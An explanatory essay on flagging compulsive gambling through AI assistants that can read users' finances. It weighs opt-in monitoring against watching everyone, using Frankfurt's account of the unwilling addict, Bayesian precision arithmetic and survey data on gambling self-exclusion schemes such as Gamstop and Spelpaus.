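# Opt-In and Precommitment as a Basis for Flagging Compulsive Behaviour

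## Flags for compulsive behaviour and the proposal to watch only those who ask

On a common philosophical account, a compulsion is a desire that a person cannot resist when acting on it. A compulsion flag is a system's judgement that a compulsion is driving a person's behaviour, either generally or in one episode. A system that issues these flags could watch everyone whose data it can reach, or only people who ask to be watched. The second option resembles gambling self-exclusion, in which a gambler makes a formal request and operators then refuse that gambler's bets for a set period. The argument for watching only those who ask is that it should produce fewer mistaken flags and leave alone everyone who never agreed to it.

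Suppose an AI assistant can read a man's messages and bank transactions. Between midnight and three on a Tuesday morning, he makes seven deposits to a betting site, starting at $40 and ending at $300. At ten to two he texts a friend that he has nearly broken even. After breakfast he asks the assistant when his electricity bill is due. All of this fits a compulsion, but it also fits a man who works late shifts, enjoys betting on tennis in other time zones, had put the money aside for it, and could have stopped whenever he liked.

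Some assistants already have this sort of access. *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tool can analyse up to two years of bank and card transactions for paying subscribers in the US, though it can't move money. ChatGPT and Gemini have similar features. *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) found that chatbots from all the leading providers answered with direct links to prediction markets where users could place bets. Deciding whether a run of ordinary charges adds up to a compulsion is much harder than spotting an unusual charge on a card.

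### The unwilling addict

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt supplied useful terms for describing the two stories. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as place a bet. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt cares most about a narrower kind, the second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

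Frankfurt imagines two drug addicts with the same physiological condition, both of whom give in every time. One hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to win. Frankfurt thinks this unwilling addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also have conflicting urges, but he never considers which he would like to win. The essay also describes a willing addict, who is delighted by his condition, according to lecture notes from Pomona College.

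All three men could easily buy the same drug at the same hours for the same money. A detector that uses only their purchases cannot tell them apart, and the difference matters a great deal to whether anyone should step in. But the unwilling addict will do things that the other two have no reason to do, such as asking for help. If the man with the seven deposits had told his assistant on a calm Sunday to stop him betting after midnight, that request would have been evidence about his second-order volitions that two years of transactions could not provide.

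Survey data also suggest that problem gamblers are much more likely than other gamblers to have sought support. The Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) is a nine-question screen with scores from 0 to 27, on which 8 or more counts as problem gambling. In the 2025 round of the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, 47.3% of past-year gamblers who scored 8 or more had sought some kind of support because of their gambling, against 0.8% of those who scored 0. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference because it leaves out gamblers who scored 1 to 7. The gap is still very large when they are included, since the survey's overall figure of 3.4% implies that roughly 1.6% of all gamblers scoring below 8 had sought support.

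Some of the gap is circular, because one of the nine questions is whether the respondent has felt they might have a problem with gambling and another is about guilt, and people who feel those things are the ones who look for help. "Support" also covers food banks and relationship counselling, which are very different from letting software monitor your bank account. The figures are therefore decent evidence that asking for help is associated with having a problem, but weaker evidence about who would sign up for monitoring.

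A request doesn't prove compulsion either, and Frankfurt's own essay gives some of the reasons. He grants that people can be as ambivalent and self-deceived about their second-order desires as about their first-order ones, and that they can form second-order volitions capriciously. He also describes a physician who treats addicts and wants to know what the craving is like. The physician wants to desire the drug but not to take it, and may prudently arrange things beforehand so that he can't. He restricts himself without being addicted, and other cautious people ask for limits too.

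A request to be watched is also evidence primarily that a person wants to be rid of a desire, whereas a compulsion flag concerns whether they can resist it. Many people wish they gambled less and could gamble less if they made the effort, while a willing addict can't stop and has no reason to ask. Concluding from a request that someone can't stop on their own therefore takes a further inference, which is usually plausible because people have little reason to ask for help with something they can manage alone.

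### What a flag is worth when the system watches everyone

Suppose that 1% of 100,000 gamblers, or 1,000 people, have a compulsion. The share of a group that has a condition, here 1%, is called the base rate or prevalence. Suppose also that a detector screens all 100,000 with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. This means it flags 80% of the people who have the compulsion and leaves 95% of those who don't unflagged.

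The detector flags 800 of the 1,000 people who have a compulsion and misses the other 200. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 people who don't have one, which comes to 4,950. Precision is the share of flagged people who really have the condition, and here it is 800 out of 5,750, or 14%. About six flags in every seven are wrong. In general, for base rate $p$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

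A more sensitive detector would hardly help. Even if it caught all 1,000 compulsive gamblers, precision would rise only to 17%. The false flags come from the 99,000 people who simply like gambling, so the detector needs higher specificity. For half the flags to be correct, with sensitivity still at 80%, specificity would have to be about 99.2%, which means wrongly flagging fewer than one in a hundred of those 99,000 people.

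A base rate of 1% is defensible but disputed. According to the trade outlet SBC News (2026), the Health Survey for England put problem gambling at 1% of adults in 2024, while the Gambling Commission's survey, published in October 2025, put it at 2.7%. The Commission's next survey, of 20,775 adults, found a rate of 2.4% among all adults and 4.0% among those who had gambled in the past year. The Commission acknowledges that its survey typically produces higher scores than face-to-face surveys, and attributes much of the difference to interviewers, whose involvement lowers scores. For an example about gamblers, 1% is probably too low, because the Health Survey's figure includes adults who never gamble.

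The table below runs the same detector over several groups, using the Commission's 2025 rates for a PGSI score of 8 or more.

| Group | Base rate | True flags per 100,000 | False flags per 100,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past-year gamblers aged 75 and over | 0.8% | 640 | 4,960 | 11% |
| The worked example | 1.0% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| All adults in Great Britain | 2.4% | 1,920 | 4,880 | 28% |
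| All past-year gamblers | 4.0% | 3,200 | 4,800 | 40% |
| Past-year gamblers aged 18 to 24 | 10.4% | 8,320 | 4,480 | 65% |

The number of false flags barely changes from row to row, and precision rises because there are more true cases to find. At 4%, the most realistic rate for gamblers in general, three in five flags are still wrong. Two assumptions in the table also favour the detector. The first is that a score of 8 or more means a compulsion, though the Commission says only that such people "may have lost control of their behaviour". The second is that error rates are the same across groups. If young gamblers more often bet late and heavily without any compulsion, the detector would wrongly flag more of them, and the 65% would fall.

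Even a specificity of 95% may be too much to expect, because ordinary gamblers do many of the things that compulsive gamblers do. Several of the Gambling Commission's nine PGSI items could leave traces in a bank statement, such as staking larger amounts to get the same excitement, going back to win back lost money, and borrowing or selling things to fund gambling, but guilt would show only if the person wrote about it. In the 2023 round of the survey, 16.1% of past-year gamblers had gone back at least sometimes to win back their losses, about four times the 4.2% who scored 8 or more. So even if every problem gambler chased losses, a detector that flagged all chasing would wrongly flag about 12% of the other gamblers. A real detector would combine many signs and presumably do better, but it would have to cut that rate to 5% to reach a specificity of 95%.

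The worked example also assumes that the detector judges each person once. An assistant that judges every session has many more chances to be wrong. If someone without a compulsion bets once a week, and each session carries an independent 5% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag over a year is 93%. In practice the errors would not be independent, since the same harmless habit would probably trigger the detector repeatedly, so some people would get dozens of false flags and others none.

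Even when a flag is correct, acting on it can be paternalism, which means interfering with a person against their will for their own good. An adult who never asked to be looked after can object to that. *Ulysses Contracts* (2002), a University of Utah dissertation, considers this objection to agreements that let others hold psychiatric patients to an earlier decision. It argues that if the patient was rational to make the agreement, enforcing it merely respects the patient's wishes.

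### Three ways of opting in

People who opt in can ask for quite different things. In self-exclusion, a person asks a gambling operator to block them. The operator has to recognise the person, which may be difficult, but it doesn't have to judge whether a particular bet is compulsive, because it refuses all of that person's bets.

A commitment device is an arrangement a person makes to restrict or penalise their own later choices. A gambler might cap his deposits at $250 a night, or hand a friend $500 to give away if he bets again before the summer. Frankfurt's physician also makes one when he puts the drug out of his own reach. Enforcing a commitment device may require someone to check a fact, such as whether the deposits have passed the cap, but it doesn't require anyone to work out why the gambler made them.

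In requested monitoring, a user asks a system to watch them and alert them or someone else. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature of this kind that OpenAI launched for self-harm, not gambling. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated systems then detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the situation. If they agree that it looks serious, the contact receives a short message giving the general reason, without a transcript. The user can remove the contact at any time. OpenAI's help page for the feature, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, adds that a conversation goes to human review only after the user has had that warning, and that a notification may not always reflect what the person is going through.

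Self-exclusion would have blocked all seven of the man's deposits, provided the site recognised him. The $250 cap would have stopped him partway through. Under requested monitoring, he would have made all seven, and his sister might have received a message, depending on whether the detector flagged them. He could ask for an alert about every bet, which would require no detector. Precision matters when he wants alerts only about the bad nights, because a detector then has to identify them.

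The proposal to watch only those who ask rests on two claims. The first is that opting in makes flags accurate, because people who ask are much more likely to have a compulsion than people who don't. The second is that opting in makes flags legitimate, because the person wanted them. Either claim could be true without the other. In the table above, watching only gamblers aged 18 to 24 raises precision from 40% to 65% without anyone's consent, so better accuracy doesn't show that the monitoring is legitimate. And a cautious man with no compulsion is entitled to ask for monitoring, but every such man who signs up makes the flags slightly less accurate.

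## How opting in changes the chance that a flag is right

In terms of accuracy, opting in is a test that people run on themselves. Its sensitivity is the share of people with a compulsion who sign up, and its specificity is the share of people without one who don't. The detector is a second test, run only on people who opt in. Doctors often use tests in sequence like this. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a strategy for latent tuberculosis that starts with a skin test and uses a second test only if the first is positive.

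### Multiplying the odds

The calculation is easier with odds than with percentages. Odds compare the number of people who have a condition with the number who don't, so a base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. A positive result multiplies the odds by the test's likelihood ratio, which is the rate of positive results among people with the condition divided by the rate among people without it. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) sets out this rule for medical tests. For the detector in the earlier example, the ratio is 80% divided by 5%, or 16.

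The likelihood ratio of opting in is the opt-in rate among people with the condition, $u_1$, divided by the opt-in rate among people without it, $u_0$. To join the two tests, you take the probability after the first as the starting probability for the second, as *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* explains. With $p$, $s$ and $c$ as in the earlier formula for precision, the odds that a flagged person who opted in really has a compulsion are

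$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{u_1}{u_0}\times\frac{s}{1-c}$$

If the system watches everyone, the middle factor is 1 and the odds that a flag is right are 16 to 99, which is the 14% precision of the earlier example. The middle factor would also be 1 if people with and without a compulsion signed up at the same rate. The system would then watch fewer people, but its flags would be no more accurate.

### How often problem gamblers self-exclude

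Research on gambling self-exclusion provides real figures for $u_1$ and $u_0$. *International Prevalence of Self-exclusion From Gambling* (Bijker, Booth and colleagues, 2023) pooled representative surveys of adults since 2010 that asked about self-exclusion. Of the fifteen surveys that qualified, eleven had data on how many people had self-excluded, and five of those gave usable rates by level of gambling risk.

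In the pooled results, 15.2% of problem gamblers had self-excluded, compared with 2.5% of moderate-risk gamblers (scores of 3 to 7) and 0.53% of low-risk gamblers (scores of 1 or 2). Dividing 15.2% by 0.53% gives a likelihood ratio of about 29.

The five surveys included only 354 problem gamblers in total, so the 15.2% is about 54 people. Twelve of the fifteen surveys came from Australia, nearly all used telephone interviews, and response rates ran from 7.5% to 44.6%. Some interviewers asked whether people had self-excluded in the past year, and others whether they had ever done so.

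The PGSI covers only the past year, so someone who self-excluded three years ago and has since recovered counts as a self-excluder without a problem. This makes the likelihood ratio look smaller than it was when people signed up. Most of the surveys also asked only recent gamblers or people above some PGSI score about self-exclusion, so they missed many people who had self-excluded and stopped gambling altogether. The proposal depends on whether people had a compulsion when they opted in, which a single later survey can't establish.

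### Better flags and fewer cases

Of the same 100,000 gamblers, 1,000 have a compulsion, with problem gambling again standing in for compulsion. At an opt-in rate of 15.2%, 152 of those 1,000 opt in. If the other 99,000 all behave like low-risk gamblers, about 525 of them opt in too. Prevalence among the people the system watches is then 152 out of 677, or about 22%.

The detector then flags about 122 of the 152 (80%) and about 26 of the 525 (5%). Precision rises from 14% to 82%, and the number of people wrongly flagged falls from 4,950 to about 26.

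Opting in is stronger evidence of a compulsion than a flag from the detector, with a likelihood ratio of 29 against 16. If you ignored the detector and assumed that everyone who opted in had a compulsion, you would be right 22% of the time, which is more often than the detector's flags are right when it is used on everyone.

Using the low-risk rate for all 99,000 people is a simplification. Some of them would be moderate-risk gamblers, who self-exclude more often. If 3,000 of them were, about 59 more people would sign up, and prevalence among those watched would be 21% instead of 22%. Most of the others would score 0 on the PGSI, and the meta-analysis has no separate rate for them. They may well self-exclude less than low-risk gamblers, which would raise the prevalence.

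Requiring people to opt in makes the flags more accurate, but it excludes most of the people the system is meant to help. Of the 1,000 people with a compulsion, 848 don't sign up, and the detector misses 30 of the 152 who do. Opt-in and detection together find about 12% of all cases, compared with 80% for the detector alone.

When a second test can only overrule positives from the first, some true cases are usually lost. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022) simulated Covid testing in 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected, in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*. A rapid antigen test alone found 14,000 infections and gave 2,400 false positives. Checking every positive with a laboratory PCR test reduced the false positives to 48, but also reduced the infections found to 12,600. If the two tests err independently, their combined sensitivity is the product of their individual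 sensitivities.

For Covid that meant 70% times 90%, or 63%. For opting in followed by the detector, it means 15.2% times 80%, which gives the 12%. Almost all of the people missed are missed because they don't opt in, so even a perfect detector would find only 152 of the 1,000.

Precision depends on the ratio between the two opt-in rates, and the number of cases found depends on how many people with a compulsion sign up. If a publicity campaign doubled both rates, precision would stay at 82% and the system would find 243 cases instead of 122. If the campaign instead doubled the rate among people with a compulsion but made everyone else five times as likely to sign up, perhaps by advertising the feature as a budgeting tool, the system would still find 243 cases, but precision would fall to 65%.

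A system that watched everyone could make a similar trade by raising the detector's threshold until it flagged only the most blatant 12% of cases. But to match the opt-in system's precision, it could flag no more than 26 of the 99,000 people without a compulsion. That specificity, 99.97%, would be hard to achieve with software that reads bank transactions.

### How firm the likelihood ratio is

The 0.53% figure is the weak point here. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.05% to 5.48%. The low-risk group, at 2,866 people, was bigger than the problem-gambling group, but its results varied widely across the five surveys. Bijker and colleagues attributed 98% of that variation to something other than chance. For problem gamblers, that share was close to zero.

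At the low end of the interval, only about 50 people without a compulsion opt in, so prevalence among those watched is 75% and precision is 98%. At the high end, about 5,400 of them opt in, prevalence is under 3%, and precision is 31%. That is still better than 14%, but more than two in three flags would be wrong. These data are much stronger evidence that opting in raises precision than they are for any particular size of increase.

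Two Swedish surveys give another estimate. Both asked members of online panels about Spelpaus, a national register through which people can block themselves from all licensed gambling operators at once. The first, *Who chooses to enroll in a new national gambling self-exclusion system?* (Håkansson and Henzel, 2020), reported answers from 1,940 people. Of the 55 problem gamblers, 9 had self-excluded, compared with 53 of the 1,830 other people with a PGSI score, which makes the likelihood ratio about 6. However, 22 of the 84 self-excluders had no PGSI score, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to about 14, depending on how many of them were problem gamblers.

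The later survey, Håkansson and Komzia (2023), *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, covered 1,505 people who had gambled in the past year. Of the 198 problem gamblers, 75 had used Spelpaus, compared with 59 of 1,291 others, so problem gamblers were about 8 times as likely to have used it.

The table below puts each set of rates through the same example, with a base rate of 1% and the same detector.

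| Who the system watches | Opt-in rate with / without a compulsion | Likelihood ratio of opting in | Prevalence among those watched | Precision | Share of all cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | n/a | 1 | 1% | 14% | 80% |
| Opt-ins, Bijker and colleagues, main estimate | 15.2% / 0.53% | 29 | 22% | 82% | 12% |
| Opt-ins, low end of the interval | 15.2% / 0.05% | 304 | 75% | 98% | 12% |
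| Opt-ins, high end of the interval | 15.2% / 5.48% | 2.8 | 3% | 31% | 12% |
| Opt-ins, Håkansson and Henzel | 16.4% / 2.9% | 6 | 5% | 48% | 13% |
| Opt-ins, Håkansson and Komzia | 37.9% / 4.6% | 8 | 8% | 57% | 30% |

The Swedish figures are questionable. About 41,000 people, roughly half a percent of Swedish adults, had registered with Spelpaus by the time of the first survey, yet 4% of the panel said they had. Bijker and colleagues excluded panel surveys from their analysis because earlier research had found that such surveys gave much higher gambling estimates than other methods.

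Careless answers in panels lower the ratio between the two opt-in rates, because they inflate a rate close to zero by a much larger proportion than a higher rate. If just 1% of people who had never self-excluded ticked "yes" by mistake, a true ratio of 29 would appear to be about 10.

However, the Swedish ratios may be the better guide to requested monitoring. Registering with Spelpaus is easy, involves no contact with a gambling company, and stops operators from sending direct marketing, so people without a problem have some reason to do it. Asking an assistant to monitor their spending would be an even smaller commitment for cautious people, since they could carry on gambling. A ratio of 6 or 8 therefore seems a safer planning assumption than 29. At the 4% base rate that the Gambling Commission found among past-year gamblers, those ratios would give precision of about 79% to 85%, compared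 with 40% if everyone were monitored.

### When the two tests make the same mistakes

Multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that the detector performs as well on people who opted in as on everybody else. This assumption, called conditional independence, means that among people with a compulsion, those who opt in and those who don't are equally likely to trigger the detector, and that the same is true among people without one. Fanshawe and colleagues describe it as a strong assumption.

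The detector's 5% false-positive rate may not hold among people who opt in. For example, a man might bet heavily most nights but be able to stop if he wanted to. Because he sometimes worries about how much he spends, he is more likely than a casual gambler to sign up for monitoring. He also makes a lot of late deposits, so he is more likely to trigger the detector. If the 525 people without a compulsion who opt in include many men like him, the detector will wrongly flag more than 5% of them.

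A medical example shows how large the effect can be. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed 1,309 patients with symptoms who had taken the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 who didn't have cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 people would have had two false positives, but 63 did. The second test was wrong for 49% of the cancer-free patients who had tested positive the first time, compared with 4% of those who had tested negative.

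Repeating a test is an extreme case of shared error, because whatever caused a wrong result the first time may well cause it again. A request for monitoring and a run of deposits differ more than two runs of the same test, so they should be wrong for the same reason less often.

Other tests have a milder version of this problem. When general practitioners test only patients with symptoms or risk factors, the healthy people in that group are closer to the borderline than healthy people in general. Usher-Smith and colleagues explain that a test designed for the whole population will therefore have lower specificity among them.

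Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found this pattern across 6,909 studies of medical tests. They sorted the studies in each meta-analysis by prevalence. In the top quarter, the odds of correctly clearing someone without the condition were 0.47 times those in the bottom quarter, while the odds of detecting the condition in someone who had it were 1.47 times as high. Shifts of that size would lower the detector's specificity from 95% to 90% and raise its sensitivity from 80% to 85%. Precision among those who opted in would then be 71% instead of 82%. The comparison is loose because the quarters don't correspond to a jump in prevalence from 1% to 22%.

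If specificity falls to 80% among people who opt in, the detector wrongly flags 105 of the 525 non-cases instead of 26, and precision drops to about 54%. Opting in can still be worthwhile if the likelihood ratio is modest or the detector does worse on volunteers, but not easily if both are true. Combining 80% specificity with the Swedish likelihood ratios gives precision of only 19% to 25%, which hardly justifies missing so many cases.

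Research on gambling accounts gives some hints about which is more likely. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers*, studied 25,720 customers of three operators, 414 of whom later self-excluded. Customers who made more deposits per session or used more payment methods were more likely to do so. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, trained a detector on the accounts of 1,287 online casino players and found that problem gamblers also made more deposits per session.

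So one behaviour predicts both opting in and a high PGSI score, but that alone doesn't violate the independence assumption. If compulsive gamblers deposit often and also self-exclude, the overlap would appear even if everyone else who opted in gambled normally. The useful comparison is among people without a compulsion, between those who opt in and those who don't.

Among people in Håkansson and Henzel's survey who scored below 3 on the PGSI, 12% of self-excluders had repeatedly struggled to pay bills in the past year, against 3% of the rest. A detector that treated trouble paying bills as a warning sign would wrongly flag a larger share of the self-excluders. But only 6% of them had bet on sport online, compared with 15% of the others, so a detector that looked only at bets might wrongly flag a smaller share. This evidence is limited because the group included just 49 self-excluders, six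 of whom had trouble paying bills, and because the ban itself, unlike monitoring, would have kept some of them from betting.

Usher-Smith and colleagues advise evaluating a test in the population where it will be used, so the obvious remedy is to check the detector on people who have opted in. The players in Auer and Griffiths's study are fairly close to that population. They found the PGSI themselves in the responsible-gambling section of the casino's site, without being prompted by the casino. People who look for a questionnaire about problem gambling are probably more like people who would ask for monitoring than the casino's average customer is.

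## Who signs up for gambling self-exclusion

People sign up for self-exclusion for different reasons, and the effort involved affects who does, but a likelihood ratio treats opting in as a yes or no. Signing up to Gamstop, Britain's national scheme for online gambling, takes only a few minutes, according to Gamstop's *Before you start*, though the block can take up to 24 hours to begin. An applicant gives enough personal details for Gamstop to confirm who they are and chooses how long the block should last. Whenever someone tries to open or use an online gambling account, the operator checks with Gamstop and turns away anyone on the register.

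Gamstop lets people exclude themselves for six months, one year, five years, or five years with automatic renewal. They cannot cancel during the term, and the block continues afterwards until they ask Gamstop to lift it.

When GamStop opened in 2018, operators could choose whether to join. Since 2020 the Gambling Commission has required every online operator it licenses to take part (Clifford, Theobald and Arora, 2021, *Evaluating the effectiveness of the national online self-exclusion scheme*). One registration therefore covers nearly all licensed online gambling, but people on the register can still play National Lottery draws online. A senior coroner raised this exemption with the Commission after a gambling-related death, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Coroner Flags GamStop's Exemption for National Lottery Draws After a Gambling-Related Death*.

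None of these steps checks whether the applicant has a gambling problem. The main deterrent to signing up is the block itself, since anyone who enjoys betting online has to give it up for at least six months.

Gamstop (2026) reported in July that 614,738 people were on its self-exclusion register. Registrations in the first half of 2026 were 16% higher than in the same months of 2025, and May set a monthly record of 12,236. Registrations by under-25s rose by 26% and now account for nearly a third of the total. Under-25s are also more likely to choose the shortest term, with 38% picking six months, compared with about a quarter of users of all ages. More than half of everyone on the register chose five years.

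### How many self-excluders have a gambling problem

The survey by Håkansson and Komzia, which gave a likelihood ratio of about 8, included 135 people who had used Spelpaus. Of these, 56% scored 8 or more on the PGSI and 13% scored 0. Of the 1,359 people who had never used it, 9% scored 8 or more and 60% scored 0.

Of the 59 self-excluders who scored below 8, 32 were in the moderate-risk group. The share who had self-excluded rose from 2% of people scoring 0 to 4% of low-risk gamblers, 17% of moderate-risk gamblers and 38% of problem gamblers. Someone who scores 6 and asks for a block counts as a false positive in the precision calculation, but they may well have a good reason for asking.

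Canadian studies have found higher rates. Cohen, McCormick and Davies, in *BCLC's Voluntary Self-Exclusion Program from the Perspectives and Experiences of Program Participants*, cite a 2008 study of 300 self-excluded people in seven provinces, 68% of whom were at high risk. Of the 326 people in their own British Columbia study, 74% were problem gamblers and 3% had no problem at all.

A big advantage of the British Columbia study is that researchers interviewed people within a month of enrolling, before many of them could have recovered. But only about one in ten of the province's new enrollees gave an interview, and they may have differed from the rest.

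Enrolling was also much harder than filling in Gamstop's form. Most people enrolled at a casino with security staff, and some then had to walk out across the gambling floor with an escort. Few people would probably do that without a serious reason. If enrolling multiplied the odds of a problem by only 8, about a quarter of casino customers would have to be problem gamblers to produce a rate of 74% among enrollees. That seems too high, even for casino customers, so the likelihood ratio was probably well above 8.

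The 2019 survey by Håkansson and Henzel is at the other extreme. The scheme was again Spelpaus, and the survey covered the Swedish public, including people who didn't gamble. Only 15% of the self-excluders with a PGSI score were problem gamblers, and 76% scored 0. Just 3% of people with no risk or low risk had self-excluded, but the survey included 1,784 of them and only 55 problem gamblers. As a result, 49 people with no risk or low risk had signed up, compared with 9 problem gamblers.

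A third survey falls in between. Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020), in *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, questioned people who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year. Of the 65 who had used Spelpaus, 26 were problem gamblers, compared with 68 of the 926 who hadn't.

| Survey | Who took part | Problem gamblers in the sample | Problem gamblers among self-excluders | Likelihood ratio |
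|---|---|---|---|---|
| Håkansson and Henzel, 2019 | General public | 3% | 15% | 5.7 |
| Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020 | Frequent online gamblers | 9% | 40% | 6.4 |
| Håkansson and Komzia, 2022 | Past-year gamblers | 13% | 56% | 8.3 |

The share of self-excluders who are problem gamblers varies almost fourfold, while the likelihood ratio stays between about 6 and 8. So the share depends heavily on how common problem gambling was in the group they came from.

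British data show the same pattern. The Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* reports that 9% of 1,007 online gamblers had signed up to Gamstop at some point, compared with 38% of those who scored 8 or more on the PGSI. Håkansson and Komzia's survey found the same two percentages. If between 5% and 15% of the British sample scored 8 or more, the likelihood ratio was between about 5 and 10.

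Another reason to be wary of the Swedish surveys is that men make up about 75% of the people on Spelpaus, but only 57% of the self-excluders in Håkansson and Widinghoff's survey and about half of those in Håkansson and Komzia's. Either these panels attract unusual self-excluders or some respondents had never self-excluded. At least one person in the 2020 survey ticked "yes" by mistake, which we know only because they said so in a comment box.

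### Why people exclude themselves

Most Gamstop users want to stop gambling. In research by Clifford and colleagues, which Gamstop commissioned, 56% wanted to stop gambling online, another 20% wanted to stop altogether, and 13% wanted a short break. In a later evaluation by the polling company Ipsos, the most common reasons for registering were to stop gambling online (55%), to regain control over one's life (55%) and to spend less money (51%) (Gamstop, 2024).

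Nearly half of users didn't give regaining control as a reason, although it is the reason that most suggests a compulsion. They may still have lacked control, because people with a serious gambling problem often describe it as a money problem. Among enrollees in British Columbia, about three-quarters of whom were problem gamblers, 61% said that losing too much money over time had played a very large role in their decision, while only 41% said the same of feeling that they were losing control.

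During the 2026 World Cup, Gamstop found that registrations usually fell while England were playing and then rose, most noticeably on the next working day. This suggests that many people sign up because of how their last few days of betting went. Someone taking precautions well in advance would have no particular reason to wait until the working day after a match.

Some people on the register aren't trying to change their own gambling. Gamstop mentions people who sign up to support someone they live with. Håkansson and Komzia suggest that relatives may also sign up to stop a gambler from using their identity. Others have recovered from a gambling problem and want to make a relapse harder. These recovered gamblers would score 0 on the PGSI and look like false positives in a survey, even though they have some of the best reasons to want a block.

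Self-exclusion from a single company attracts a wider mix of people. *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling* (Catania and Griffiths, 2021) reviews several studies of it. In one, 26.3% of self-excluders excluded themselves because they were annoyed with the operator. In another, 23.3% had made no deposits in the previous year, and in a third, a quarter had excluded themselves on the day they opened the account.

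Catania and Griffiths then analysed the accounts of 7,732 British customers of the betting site Unibet who had excluded themselves for six months, using data from January 2017 to May 2018. About 19% excluded themselves within a day of starting to gamble there, and another 31% within a week. Only 21% had been active for more than three months.

Catania and Griffiths compared Unibet customers who had excluded themselves with 141 others who had told staff that they were addicted, and whose accounts the company then closed permanently. The 141 had spent an average of £2,584 each, compared with £200 for customers who excluded themselves on the first day and £306 for those who did so later in the first week. Catania and Griffiths conclude that self-excluders are too varied to treat as one group, and that self-exclusion is not a reliable stand-in for problem gambling.

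The spending comparison is weaker evidence than the timing figures because it uses each customer's total spending at Unibet, and people who left within a day had hardly any time to spend money. Losing £200 on a new site and asking to be locked out the same day is consistent with a compulsion. Catania and Griffiths also describe the first-day group at one point as having no gambling activity, which is hard to reconcile with that £200.

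The comparison group is also odd because it contains only people who told staff about an addiction. Anyone with the same addiction who clicked the self-exclusion button without telling staff is counted among the 7,732.

Unibet could see only its own accounts. Gamstop didn't open until April 2018, so for most of the study period a British gambler who wanted to stop had to exclude himself from each site separately. Suppose a man who has already blocked himself from four other sites relapses one night, opens a Unibet account, loses £150, and blocks himself from it the next morning. Unibet's records would show a customer who barely gambled. Catania and Griffiths acknowledge that their participants may have had accounts elsewhere, but the data can't show how many were like this man.

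Catania worked for Kindred Group, Unibet's parent company, which has an interest in the conclusion that self-exclusion is a poor sign of harm. Access to the data is restricted because they are commercially sensitive. The timing figures are simple counts and fit the earlier studies, so they are probably right, but the interpretation deserves more suspicion.

Whatever the true mix of self-excluders at Unibet, it probably doesn't carry over to a national register. A customer who is annoyed about a delayed withdrawal can exclude himself from one site and bet on another that evening. If he joins Gamstop instead, he loses access to every licensed site for at least six months, which is a lot to give up over a complaint about one of them.

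### Whether the signal weakens as schemes grow

Gamstop's growth among young people could mean that more people without a gambling problem are registering. SBC News' *GAMSTOP warns of a 31% surge in under-25s self-exclusion* (2025) reports that under-25s made up 24% of new registrations in the second half of 2024. A year later, their share was 29%. Briggs (2026), in *Gamstop Online reports surge in self-exclusion amongst under-25s*, describes the shift as "early, possibly preventative use". Gamstop also sees young people's preference for six-month terms as evidence that they are using the scheme preventively.

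People seem to be choosing shorter self-exclusion terms. Clifford and colleagues found that 71% of users chose five years, whereas SBC News' *Gamstop data suggests youth more conscious about gambling* (2026) gives 47% for registrations in the second half of 2025. Some of that drop may be due to who took part in the earlier research.

Choosing a short exclusion is weak evidence that someone has no gambling problem. A twenty-year-old might balk at five years, a quarter of his life so far, however serious his problem. In Håkansson and Widinghoff's survey, people who chose the longest exclusion were not significantly more likely than other self-excluders to have a moderate or serious gambling problem. Only 17 people chose the longest exclusion, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

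Young gamblers are also more likely to have a gambling problem. The Gambling Commission's rate was 10.4% for those aged 18 to 24, against 4.0% for all ages. In a student survey that Gamstop helped commission, 17% of those who gamble were classed as at high risk of harm.

Problem gambling is more common among 18-to-24s, so even if many of them signed up preventively, a young self-excluder could still be more likely than average to have a problem. With a likelihood ratio of 8, about 25% of self-excluders in the all-ages group would be problem gamblers, compared with 48% of those aged 18 to 24. The ratio for the younger group would have to fall below about 3 before its self-excluders were less likely to have a problem than those in the all-ages group.

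Sweden is a rough test of whether growth weakens the signal. About 41,000 people had joined Spelpaus by September 2019, and nearly 80,000 had a block in force by September 2022, according to *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*. Over roughly the same period, the likelihood ratio in the three surveys rose from 5.7 to 8.3. The surveys sampled different groups, and chance alone could explain the difference (the 95% confidence intervals are about 3 to 11 for the first survey and 6 to 11 for the last), so this is not good evidence of a real rise. Still, a fall would have been more likely if growth had badly weakened the signal.

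Growth in sign-ups must eventually weaken the signal, though. The opt-in rate among people with a problem can't exceed 100%, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the opt-in rate among everyone else. The ratio can be at most 20 if 5% of people without a problem sign up, and at most 5 if 20% do. Gamstop is far from that level, with only about 1% of British adults registered, but a free spending alert that takes one tap to switch on could reach it quickly.

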